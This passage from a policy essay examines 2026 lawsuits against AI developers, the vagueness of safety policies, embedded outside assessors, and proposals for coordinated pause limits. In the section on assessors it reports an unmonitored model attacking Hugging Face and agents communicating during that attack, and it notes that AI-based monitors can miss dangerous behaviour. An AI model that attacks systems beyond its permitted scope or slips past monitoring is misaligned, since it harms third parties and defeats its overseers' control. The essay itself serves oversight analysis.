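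A separate suit under the same Unfair Competition Law goes much further. On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They argue that none of the companies has a realistic plan for preventing harm from systems it can't reliably control. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

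Both suits could make companies more careful about what they write, but also vaguer. A court can check "We monitor every test" against the company's records, whereas "we may apply monitoring as appropriate" is almost impossible to prove false. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to use the vaguer sentence and to mention fewer dangers. Legislators can limit this by requiring companies to address particular matters, as California and the EU both do to some extent. But California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, which leaves them plenty of room to be vague.

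### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who see only the published policy can check its wording but not what happens in the laboratory. They couldn't have known in July that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and described in detail how the agents had communicated, but only after the attack.

METR has also told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain those models with written instructions (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Either method can fail without the failure showing in a published policy. A company could truthfully report that it monitors every test even if the monitoring model missed most of the dangerous behaviour. Someone would have to check the alerts and a sample of what the monitor let through to know whether the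 monitoring worked.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, and OpenAI has arrangements with four groups. An assessor with access to the right systems could have asked before the July test whether the monitoring was switched on. Assessors could also check promises that outsiders otherwise can't, such as whether staff run the required tests before using a new model internally. The Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it began rather than afterwards.

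How much these arrangements achieve will depend on their terms. An assessor who sees only what the company chooses to show her may miss the same incidents as the public. The Attorney General of California says that even his subpoenas didn't get him a full account of the incidents OpenAI knew about, and a private group can't issue subpoenas. If the company can also end the contract or edit the report, the assessor has a reason to soften her criticism. She would be in a stronger position if she could publish her findings without approval and take urgent concerns directly to a regulator. Even then, vague commitments would limit what she could find. If the policy says only that the company "may consider" a pause, she could report that it considered one and decided to continue, but not that it broke the policy.

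### The proposals for shared limits

Companies that abandon promises because their rivals haven't made them could try making the same promises together. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute was unimpressed by these statements. Any pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms they could verify. No company had offered to go first. The proposals didn't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

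On November 30, both companies called for shared limits. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to justify its safeguards before passing each agreed limit, which partly settles what would start a pause. A company could no longer argue that pausing would just hand the lead to a less careful rival, because the rival would face the same limit.

An agreement among developers to stop training at a certain limit would work only if each company could trust the others to comply. If one of three developers secretly trained past the limit, the other two would lose their lead and might not find out for months. They would also have a reason to cheat if they suspected that another company already was. Embedded assessors could help if they checked every company in the same way and could tell the others when one had crossed the limit.

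A company that refused to join would be harder to deal with, because it would have no assessor inside. Governments could make the limits compulsory, but one government can bind only the developers in its jurisdiction, and the same argument about rivals would then apply between countries.
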